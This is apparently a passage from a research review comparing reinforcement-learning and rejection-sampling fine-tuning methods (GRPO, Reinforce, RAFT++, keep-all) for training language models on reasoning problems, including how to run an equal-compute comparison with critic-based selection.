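Reinforce, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, rewards right solutions and penalizes wrong ones without comparing them within a group. In the ablation, GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came mainly from ignoring problems on which every sample is wrong. Scaling rewards by the group's standard deviation added little. The keep-all rule also ignores problems with no correct samples, because they leave it nothing to keep, so it gets the same benefit without a critic.

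The ablation does not explain the remaining gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its outputs lost variety sooner. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that wrong samples help keep the model exploring.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap. With 19,200 samples for each method, GRPO beat keep-all fine-tuning by 8.4 points on a set of easy problems and 9.2 on a mixed set. But Chaudhry generated all the keep-all data from the base model, on only 100 problems, whereas Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and sampled from the current model throughout. In another comparison, drawing fresh samples in three rounds recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. The keep-all data also underrepresented hard problems, which made up 34% of the mixed set but only 7% of the training examples. Capping the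 number of examples per problem might have helped, and would have required no extra compute.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared ranking verified outputs with a critic to keeping all of them at equal total compute. Wang and colleagues equalized compute only for fine-tuning, and their critic ranked all the agent's work rather than just the verified outputs.

*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compares selection rules on the same samples. A teacher model wrote five pieces of reasoning for each example, and the researchers scored each piece by how much it helped to predict the right item. Training on the highest-scoring piece improved ranking quality by 27% over training on a random piece and by 37% over training on the first piece with a positive score. Since 94% of the pieces had positive scores, the random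 and first-positive rules should have performed about equally. The difference between them suggests considerable noise, though less than the gain from choosing the highest-scoring piece.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) is closer to self-training because the model judged its own outputs. Using those judgments to choose pairs of right and wrong solutions raised pass@1 by 5.4 points over random pairs. The method trains the model on preferences, so some of the gain may come from better-chosen wrong solutions.

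A direct test would give the keep-all run extra samples or updates that use as much compute as the critic. If the critic is already trained and reads each output once, this allows about 2% more sampling, so comparing the two methods on the same pool of verified outputs would be close to an equal-compute test. If the critic writes out its reasoning about every output, the keep-all run could draw two and a half times as many samples.
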